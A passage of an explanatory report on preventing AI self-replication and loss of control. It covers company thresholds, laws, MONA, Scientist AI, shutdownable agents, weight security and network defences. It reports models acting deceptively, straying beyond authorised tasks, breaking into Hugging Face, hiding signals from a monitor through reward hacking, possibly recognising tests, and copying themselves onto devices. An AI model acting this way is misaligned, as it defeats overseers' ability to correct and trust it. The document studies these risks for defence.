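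On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations is sensible because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, but doing so also makes the decision hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers.

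Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, outside review of its risk reports, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which other AI systems would search for signs of problems. It had also planned to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met.

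### Did companies drop thresholds as their models approached them?

Critics charge that companies remove limits when they are about to become inconvenient. The dates support this to different degrees in different cases.

The charge is weakest for Anthropic's first change on replication. In October 2024 the company had a plausible reason, and nobody had yet published a demonstration of a language model setting up a full working copy of itself. Experimenters have since demonstrated replication repeatedly. Yet, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, replication no longer triggers ASL-3 safeguards at Anthropic or gates releases at OpenAI. Whatever the motives were, the threshold would have been more useful in 2026 than it was in 2023.

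OpenAI's revision is harder to judge because the company published its criteria and applied them to every category, but also loosened other rules. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework allowed it to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided, and several praised the company for voluntarily publishing an updated framework.

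The strongest evidence for the charge comes from Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. This document would explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

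Anthropic disclosed the problem. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it didn't want to rely on its own subjective judgement about the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. It also declared the new threshold met within nine months, which a company trying to avoid its own limits would be unlikely to do. However, making that declaration had become much less burdensome. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, since doing so could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

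The change to Anthropic's commitment to pause upset people most. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic does not yet match them. Neither is likely while several companies are racing one another. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which is a much weaker promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's documents for investors to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

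Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive after studying it. They note that a footnote in the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that it would break. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Their reasoning about Anthropic is persuasive, but it also lends considerable support to the case for a ban. If the most safety-minded developers can't keep a conditional promise while their competitors carry on, the promise needs to be legally binding.

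### What the law requires

Legislators have built on the companies' frameworks. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and mentions self-replication as one possible source. Signatories must set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

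California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The state sets no capability thresholds of its own. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The maximum fine is a million dollars per violation.

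New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Hochul's amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The New York act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws have already led OpenAI to put loss of control back into its written policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But OpenAI still regards the Preparedness Framework, which treats replication as a subject for research, as the foundation of its approach.

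### A launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows what tests can do and how much they can miss. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that when the company revised its framework in 2025, the company had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the highest level, "Critical". That question became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

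By then, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This is a serious weakness in any policy that adds safeguards only after a test shows the need for them, because a model whose ability is underestimated will lack safeguards it needs.

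In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold, and began rewriting the framework. It also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The new system checks everything the model writes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, using roughly 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

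Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal test results (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

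This is good evidence that a large company will sometimes give up a valuable launch because of a test. But the tests measured propensity, and Cohen's objection that models may recognise a test applies most strongly to tests of that kind. GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so it either didn't recognise the tests or didn't act on that. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed. The pass alone doesn't show whether the model's behaviour had improved or it was better at being tested.

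OpenAI also chose the tests, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. In November it gave four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Outside assessors make it harder for a company to misjudge or ignore its own results. They are less help with a model that has learned to pass the tests, which is one reason some researchers would rather change how developers train models.

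## The case for training systems that do not plan far ahead

Some researchers would let developers keep building powerful systems but change the training objective. They think the motive to escape control comes from that objective, and that a different one could remove the motive while keeping most of the useful skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted sum of present and future rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, and the later terms can give a system a reason to resist being switched off. Researchers have proposed cutting this sum short, replacing its later terms with a person's judgement, training a system only to predict, or making an agent indifferent to the number of terms.

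### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the sealed-room design that Cohen later described in interviews. Their agent maximises

*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ

where *n* is the last step of the current episode. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing. The agent runs on a computer in a closed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives the rewards. When the operator presses the button to leave, any remaining steps get a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then does the door open. All the rewards the agent was maximising are fixed by then, so it has nothing to gain from power outside.

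The researchers noticed that the problem with the camera in Cohen's thought experiment could still arise here. The agent might conclude that its goal is to increase the number stored in the computer's memory, not the reward the operator gives. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process after leaving the room that would end with somebody altering the memory.

Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to simulate during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis in which outside events affect this episode's reward must track those events while the episode runs, which should take extra memory. A harmless hypothesis can treat the outside world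 as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, as the memory penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

The proof assumes that the dangerous hypotheses need more memory. The evidence for this is weak: among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The proof also guarantees safe behaviour only eventually, which allows for dangerous behaviour early on.

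The design should still let the agent perform well. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the researchers prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, though they expect it to do far better. But the proof is for an ideal agent that considers an enormous range of possible worlds, which no real computer could do. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later extension, adds that the result depends critically on the agent exploring to gain information, because random exploration fails in general environments.

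The practical drawback is the agent's isolation. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that such an agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. It could help design a drug trial but not run one. It would also have reason to give answers that are convincing but not necessarily correct. Cohen and colleagues reply that this failure isn't dangerous, so people can experiment until they fix it. For example, operators could ask the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal, and become better judges over time.

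### Scoring each step of the work

Process supervision is much closer to how companies train models today. An overseer scores each step of the work instead of only the final result. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They found that a model trained on people's judgements of each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. The method is expensive because people have to label the individual steps.

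It seems natural to expect safety from this as well, since somebody has looked at every step. However, if *p* is the score for a step, developers usually still train the model to maximise

*p*₀ + γ*p*₁ + γ²*p*₂ + …

often with a reward for the outcome at the end. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this favours work that looks good at each step and also leads to a high score later. A model can therefore learn an early step that looks innocent but makes the later steps easier to cheat on. They call this multi-step reward hacking, where a reward hack is any behaviour that scores well but that the designers would not want if they understood it.

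### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It cuts the sum off after the first term and adds an overseer's judgement in place of the rest. Training favours the action that maximises

*r*₀ + *a*₀

where *a*₀, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the whole task. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model, and can spend a long time on one judgement, because the training doesn't have to happen in real time. The one thing the overseer must not do is watch what the step actually leads to and score that.

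In Camera Dropbox, the smallest of DeepMind's test environments, an agent on a grid with two boxes is supposed to push one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the game continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

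As an example with made-up distances and no discount, suppose the honest route takes 6 moves, while blocking the camera and delivering both boxes takes 17. The overseer scores each move by the reward that an honest finish from the new position would earn. A move towards the box leaves 5 moves, so its approval is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A move towards the camera leaves 7, so its approval is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93.

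| First move | Value in ordinary training | Value in MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94 |
| Towards the camera | 2 − 0.17 = 1.83 | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 |

Ordinary training steers the agent towards the camera, while MONA steers it towards the box. MONA does this even if the overseer doesn't know that blocking the camera is a trick, as long as the overseer sees no point in the agent going there. The agent may be able to predict that the trick would earn a reward of 1.83, but MONA never rewards it for acting on that prediction.

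Suppose the overseer breaks the rule by letting the agent play on after its first move and using the final score as the approval. The move towards the camera then gets an approval of 1.84 and a total of 1.83, exactly as in ordinary training.

### What DeepMind's experiments found

In Camera Dropbox, the agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps did. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a somewhat longer optimisation horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

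The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on tests the researchers had kept back. They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways.

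In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based only on the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality covertly through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 left over each year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but said the same finances needed "careful consideration" when the teacher was English. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

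The loan task also showed that the protection can easily fail. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back because the model being trained had learned to influence the frozen copy.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, because both methods used the same step scores. But the tasks are tiny, and the researchers designed them to reward cheating. The language model tasks took two steps and the small grid tasks took a few dozen, far fewer than an agent would take while working on a company's software for a week.

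Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a less reliable overseer. In DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version of the task, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath confirmed these figures from the data, then ran new training in which simple classifiers that had learned to recognise good behaviour replaced the perfect overseer. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

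Heath does not read much into this, because the new runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails to push a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. Whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer is probably the most important open question about the method.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

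The loss in performance need not be large when the overseer is good. MONA provably finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent gets at least as much reward as it would by imitating that expert. But someone has to supply this foresight for every kind of task, which takes a lot of work.

A developer can save effort by giving the overseer better tools, but this carries some risk. For instance, the overseer could ask a prediction market whether a step will lead to success. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the step without understanding why it would work.

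DeepMind's researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still catch most reward hacking by monitoring and then correct the reward. They expect this to stop working as abilities grow, especially if models seem capable of self-replication, because an agent might become too widely distributed to correct. This reasoning is sensible, but companies that follow it would have to adopt a method that can reduce performance just when unrestricted training has become most valuable.

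### A system that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio proposes that developers stop training AI for results altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and a range of actions to pursue them with. Their "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give the probability that a statement is true.

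The training target contains no reward for consequences. For each theory about the world, the system should approximate

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

which means that a theory gains weight by explaining the data well and by being simple. The system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Each question then has one correct output, given the data and the initial weights, which leaves no room for choosing an answer because of its effects. A real network would only approximate this output, but more computing power should bring it closer.

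*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules for training. The first is to record most text as something somebody said, so that "Author A wrote X" remains separate from "X is true". The system then treats a diary in which someone plots revenge as evidence about its writer, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it. The second is never to select a version of the system based on what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even pick the version whose forecasts later proved most accurate, because a version could score well by making its own forecasts come true.

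They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective before any training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share, so the risk of getting a dangerous predictor is at most *R* times *C*. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million, but nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is modest because nothing in the training rewards harm.

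One objection is that the network could develop a goal of its own and answer honestly except when it matters. The researchers reply that such a network would have to reveal its reasoning in its written explanations or keep up a pattern of wrong probabilities, which the training penalises. They admit that some internal beliefs might never be put into words. Their reply is strongest for harms that require many false answers. The training would hardly penalise a few wrong answers to rare questions, even if those were enough to cause harm, and the researchers explicitly exclude harm from single mistakes from their argument.

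Progress since 2025 has been mostly theoretical. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case in July and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The case describes what the text-labelling step must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it, and LawZero's research page lists no finished Scientist AI. LawZero has also found that models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect certain disturbances to their internal activity. One of these disturbances resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training.

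LawZero argues that this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but a system that only predicts doesn't do the work companies buy agents to do. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help scientists and to act as a guardrail, blocking actions proposed by other AI systems that look too harmful. They plan to start by adapting an existing model as a guardrail, with weaker guarantees.

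### How long plans could come back

A model with a one-step objective can still follow a long plan that it learned somewhere else. Language models first learn by imitating text, including text about plans that take years. Developers also train models to have a consistent character, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a character might pursue reward hacks that MONA never encouraged. They cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who warned in 2020 that a short-sighted training process could still produce a model that optimises for something within a single run. They reply that MONA removes one incentive for long-term scheming but guarantees nothing about the others. They add that a model is much less likely to stumble on a harmful plan than to find one through training that searches for it.

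An agent that keeps notes can also carry out a long plan by writing down the next stage and picking it up a day later. MONA doesn't reward the agent for leaving itself secret messages, but the agent might still do so if it learned the habit by imitation. The Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory between questions, although the program around it can.

Finally, a user can build a long plan by repeatedly calling a system that only plans a short way ahead. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The combined system is an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself has no goal. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block questions or answers that carry too much risk. This guardrail would need to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and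 a user who controlled the hardware could presumably remove it. They acknowledge that technical measures alone won't be enough and that laws and treaties will also be necessary.

MONA agents are designed to work through chains of short steps, with the overseer supplying the plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size that would let an agent do something unacceptable, but nobody knows how small that size is for a very capable agent.

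### Could developers remove the skill itself?

If models learn to plan from human text, developers might be able to prevent or undo that learning. Data filtering removes selected documents before training, and unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Both methods have had some success with specific subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

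Unlearning has proved easier to reverse. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used unlearning methods to make models forget a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

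Neither experiment tried to remove a general skill, and planning looks like a much harder target. Facts about a particular virus appear in a limited number of documents, whereas descriptions of people pursuing goals over time appear in novels, court judgments, recipes and software manuals. A filter that caught them all would leave little to train on. Any later reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would also tend to teach the skill again. Filtering could still be useful for narrower purposes, such as keeping technical material about replication out of a model, but an agent that can search the web may look it up.

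### Agents that don't mind how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would leave an agent's planning unchanged and remove its interest in its own survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the central condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies it prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It would rather collect five coins than three in a ten-hour run. But it has no preference between five coins in ten hours and one coin in two hours, and it still has none if the five coins become six. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

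Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Thornley and colleagues had introduced the basic reward in 2024. Leaving out a normalising factor, the reward for one game is

λ^*k* × (coins collected / most coins possible in a game of that length)

where λ is slightly below 1 and *k* counts how often the agent has already chosen the same length in a series of games. The fraction rewards good work within whatever length the agent chooses, and the λ term makes it costly to keep choosing the same one. Take ten games with two possible lengths, λ at 0.9, and perfect coin collecting. An agent that always prolongs the game earns about 6.5 in total. One that chooses between the lengths at random earns about 8.0 on average. Since the agent can't tell how far through the series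 it is, random choice is its best policy.

The trained agents came close to the best possible scores both for collecting coins and for choosing evenly between lengths. But the coin score compares each game only with others of the same length, so it doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a shorter game. If a long game offers ten coins and a short one offers four, an agent that chooses evenly collects seven on average, three fewer than one that always presses the button. Thornley argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that these agents could still be useful outside such games because, with some further conditions, they would choose whichever plan does best across the possible lengths, while ignoring how likely each length is.

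POST doesn't shorten an agent's plans, so it doesn't prevent harm that the agent can do before anyone stops it. Replication also complicates how a run is defined. If a run ends when the original agent stops, two runs can have the same length even though one leaves a copy collecting coins elsewhere. An agent that valued those coins could satisfy POST and still prefer to leave the copy behind. The definition of a run would therefore have to include any copies, which isn't an issue in a grid world with one agent and a few buttons.

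## The case for making computers and networks hard to spread through

All the proposals so far depend on AI developers cooperating. Many people in computer security assume that some developers won't cooperate, or will try to and fail. A company may publish a capable model, or a thief may steal one and tell it to spread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, points out that no company controls where an open-weight model runs. On this view, the sensible response is to secure the computers and networks where a copy could run.

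A self-sustaining copy of a model needs the model's weights, a computer to run them on, money, accounts with companies that sell services, and time before anyone notices it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a similar breakdown of acquiring resources, exfiltrating weights, getting onto computing hardware, and persisting there. This breakdown helps defenders because a copy has to meet most of these needs continually, and failing to meet one may be enough to stop it. Defences that target these needs also work whether a model is pursuing its own objective or following a criminal's instructions, so defenders can build them without first determining the model's goals.

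### Keeping the weights from leaving

Developers that keep their model weights private have to protect them from thieves and possibly from the model itself. The usual standard is the five security levels (SLs) that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, based on the attackers each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
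| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same hackers |

According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

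Companies don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards belong to a different scale despite the similar name. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they are meant partly to prevent theft of model weights, but the standard doesn't cover the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

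Suppliers are another weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used access Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model through someone else's access is much less serious than taking its weights, because the developer can cut the access off. The incident still mattered because Anthropic had restricted this model for its hacking ability.

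Several groups are trying to make SL5 achievable. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force that is building prototypes and an Intelligence Security Lab that is developing highly secure computing clusters. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for defending against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It also aims to keep researchers productive, since much of the burden of security falls on them. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Moving all the weights into a guarded data centre is safer but slows everyday experiments.

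One of the cheaper protections is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. This works because the weights are so large. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes, and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take about 23 days. The same connection could carry 200 text answers of five kilobytes every second, so customers who only want text would hardly notice the limit, though it would affect customers who want video and engineers with a good reason to move large files. Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind and hopes eventually to make them so tight that it would be very hard for an intruder to remove the weights before someone noticed.

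A rival could also steal the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge and notes that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Good weight security may therefore keep an ability exclusive only briefly. It also does nothing about models whose weights are already public, so defences against those have to start with the hardware.

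### Checking who rents the hardware

The obvious way to get hardware is to rent it from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on its computers over the internet. Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government apply the same idea to companies that rent out AI hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* would also have providers secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

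In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to disclose foreign customers' names and internet addresses and to report suspicious activity (Fortune, 2024). According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, these duties would extend to foreign companies that resell American services. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises a copy dated March 2025, when the rule was still not final. In January 2026 members of Congress were drafting a bill for similar checks.

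These proposals are a poor fit for replication. They are meant to reveal foreign companies that train large models on American hardware, but replication only requires running an existing model, which takes far less computing power. A rule that covered replication would have to apply to small rentals, including those by students, hobbyists and tiny companies that can now rent a server in minutes with a bank card. Providers could spare most of these customers by checking only those who rent specialised AI chips, but small models can run without such chips.

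There is some evidence that identity checks would help. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models had trouble passing them. The models were consistently good at tasks such as navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto the hardware and keep their access to it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so renting a server is probably still easy for them, but identity checks may not remain hard. Checking documents also does little if a person with genuine papers is helping the model.

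### Securing household devices

A copy could also take over other people's hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Criminals already use such devices. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, infected more than two million, most of them off-brand TV boxes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

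Manufacturers could prevent much of this by giving every device its own password, shutting off remote access that owners don't need, and supplying security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required sellers to state how long they will provide updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but most of its requirements don't apply until December 2027. These measures make devices slightly more expensive, and an owner whose oven has stopped receiving updates may have to disconnect it or buy another.

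Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, criticised Anthropic's experiment because the researchers had "deliberately left unauthenticated" the machines that the model was supposed to reach, meaning it needed no password to get in. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of an imminent threat, but it is also a good argument for hardening devices. If the experiment needed open machines to work, securing real ones should make it harder for a model to spread. The least secure devices come from little-known brands with no reputation to lose, and British and EU regulators have little power over them. Online shops and customs officers may be better placed to keep these devices out, but they can't do anything about those already in use.

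### Limiting money and running time

A copy running on rented hardware has to pay the rental fees. The largest models that Pan and colleagues tested take up about 246 gigabytes each, so a copy of one needs at least four 80-gigabyte chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour, the copy needs $288 a day. On a new account with a $500 spending limit, it would stop in less than two days unless someone raised the limit.

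Cloud providers, payment companies and businesses that deploy agents could all set such limits. Many already offer them to protect customers from surprise bills, though some budget tools only send a warning. To control replication, a limit has to stop the machine, and the agent must not be able to change it. Providers could also cap running time, ending a job after, say, 24 hours unless a person renews it. Osogami proposes a similar limit on consecutive actions, but the agent itself would keep count, whereas a provider that controls the hardware can enforce a limit without the agent's cooperation.

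The caps would disrupt customers with long or unpredictable computing jobs. A laboratory might lose a week's simulation because nobody renewed it on a Sunday, and a shop whose agent handles orders might hit its limit on the busiest day of the year. Providers could relax the limits for customers with a good record. That would reduce the disruption but make established accounts more attractive to thieves. Neither kind of cap affects a copy running on a hijacked television, because it uses the owner's device and electricity rather than a provider's computers.

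### Giving agents permissions that people can withdraw

An agent needs accounts to earn money or rent a server. Companies could require it to present an identifier that records who operates it and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The identifier would need a cryptographic signature so that a program could not simply type in another agent's name. An agent without an identifier could still read public web pages, but a bank or cloud provider could refuse to open an account for it.

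People can let an agent do certain things in their account without giving it their password. Many websites already let people do this with other programs, through a standard called OAuth. The program receives a digital token that works only for certain actions, such as reading a calendar, and the person can revoke it later. In October 2025 Visa, working with the internet company Cloudflare, introduced a way for shops to recognise approved shopping agents by their signatures. Such schemes are useful for commerce, but they are voluntary and cover only a small part of what agents do.

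Revocation works best against an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet, because the model's developer can close the account that the agent and its copies use. An agent running its own open-weight model doesn't need such an account, although it may still depend on a bank or a cloud provider.

Identifiers don't help services recognize agents that lack them, and a rogue copy has no reason to carry one voluntarily. The scheme therefore works only if services treat unidentified visitors with more suspicion, and many of those visitors will be people. Someone who wants to use a website anonymously, perhaps for a good reason, might have to prove they are human. Requiring such proof seems reasonable for renting a rack of AI chips but not for reading the news.

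### Noticing a copy and removing it

Security experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that copying a large model, which means moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network, would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Small models are harder to spot by volume alone. A model with nine billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about as much as a few hours of very high-definition film.

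The advice in Anthropic's study therefore focuses on where the data goes. According to Stanciuc, a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, so internet providers could detect the transfers and quarantine the affected customers. Providers would also have some time to react. Anthropic estimated that preparing a device to run a model took 28 to 51 hours with the smaller model tested and 71 to 150 hours with a larger one, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) by the security company Red Code. The company also recommends watching for household devices that run heavy computations for a long time and setting up honeypots, which are decoy machines that capture whatever attacks them.

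Internet providers can look for these patterns without reading anyone's messages, but they would have to examine records of which devices communicate with each other. They would also make mistakes. For example, someone backing up photos to a relative's house sends large files between two homes that may never have exchanged any before. If the provider responds by cutting off the household, someone may be unable to work or may lose their only telephone. Isolating only the suspected device would be much better where the equipment allows it.

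Once copies of a self-replicating model are detected, someone has to remove them. Police have some experience removing ordinary malicious software. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and later used the network to distribute an update that removed the software. A self-replicating model might have no central servers controlling its copies, so a plan that relies on seizing them could fail.

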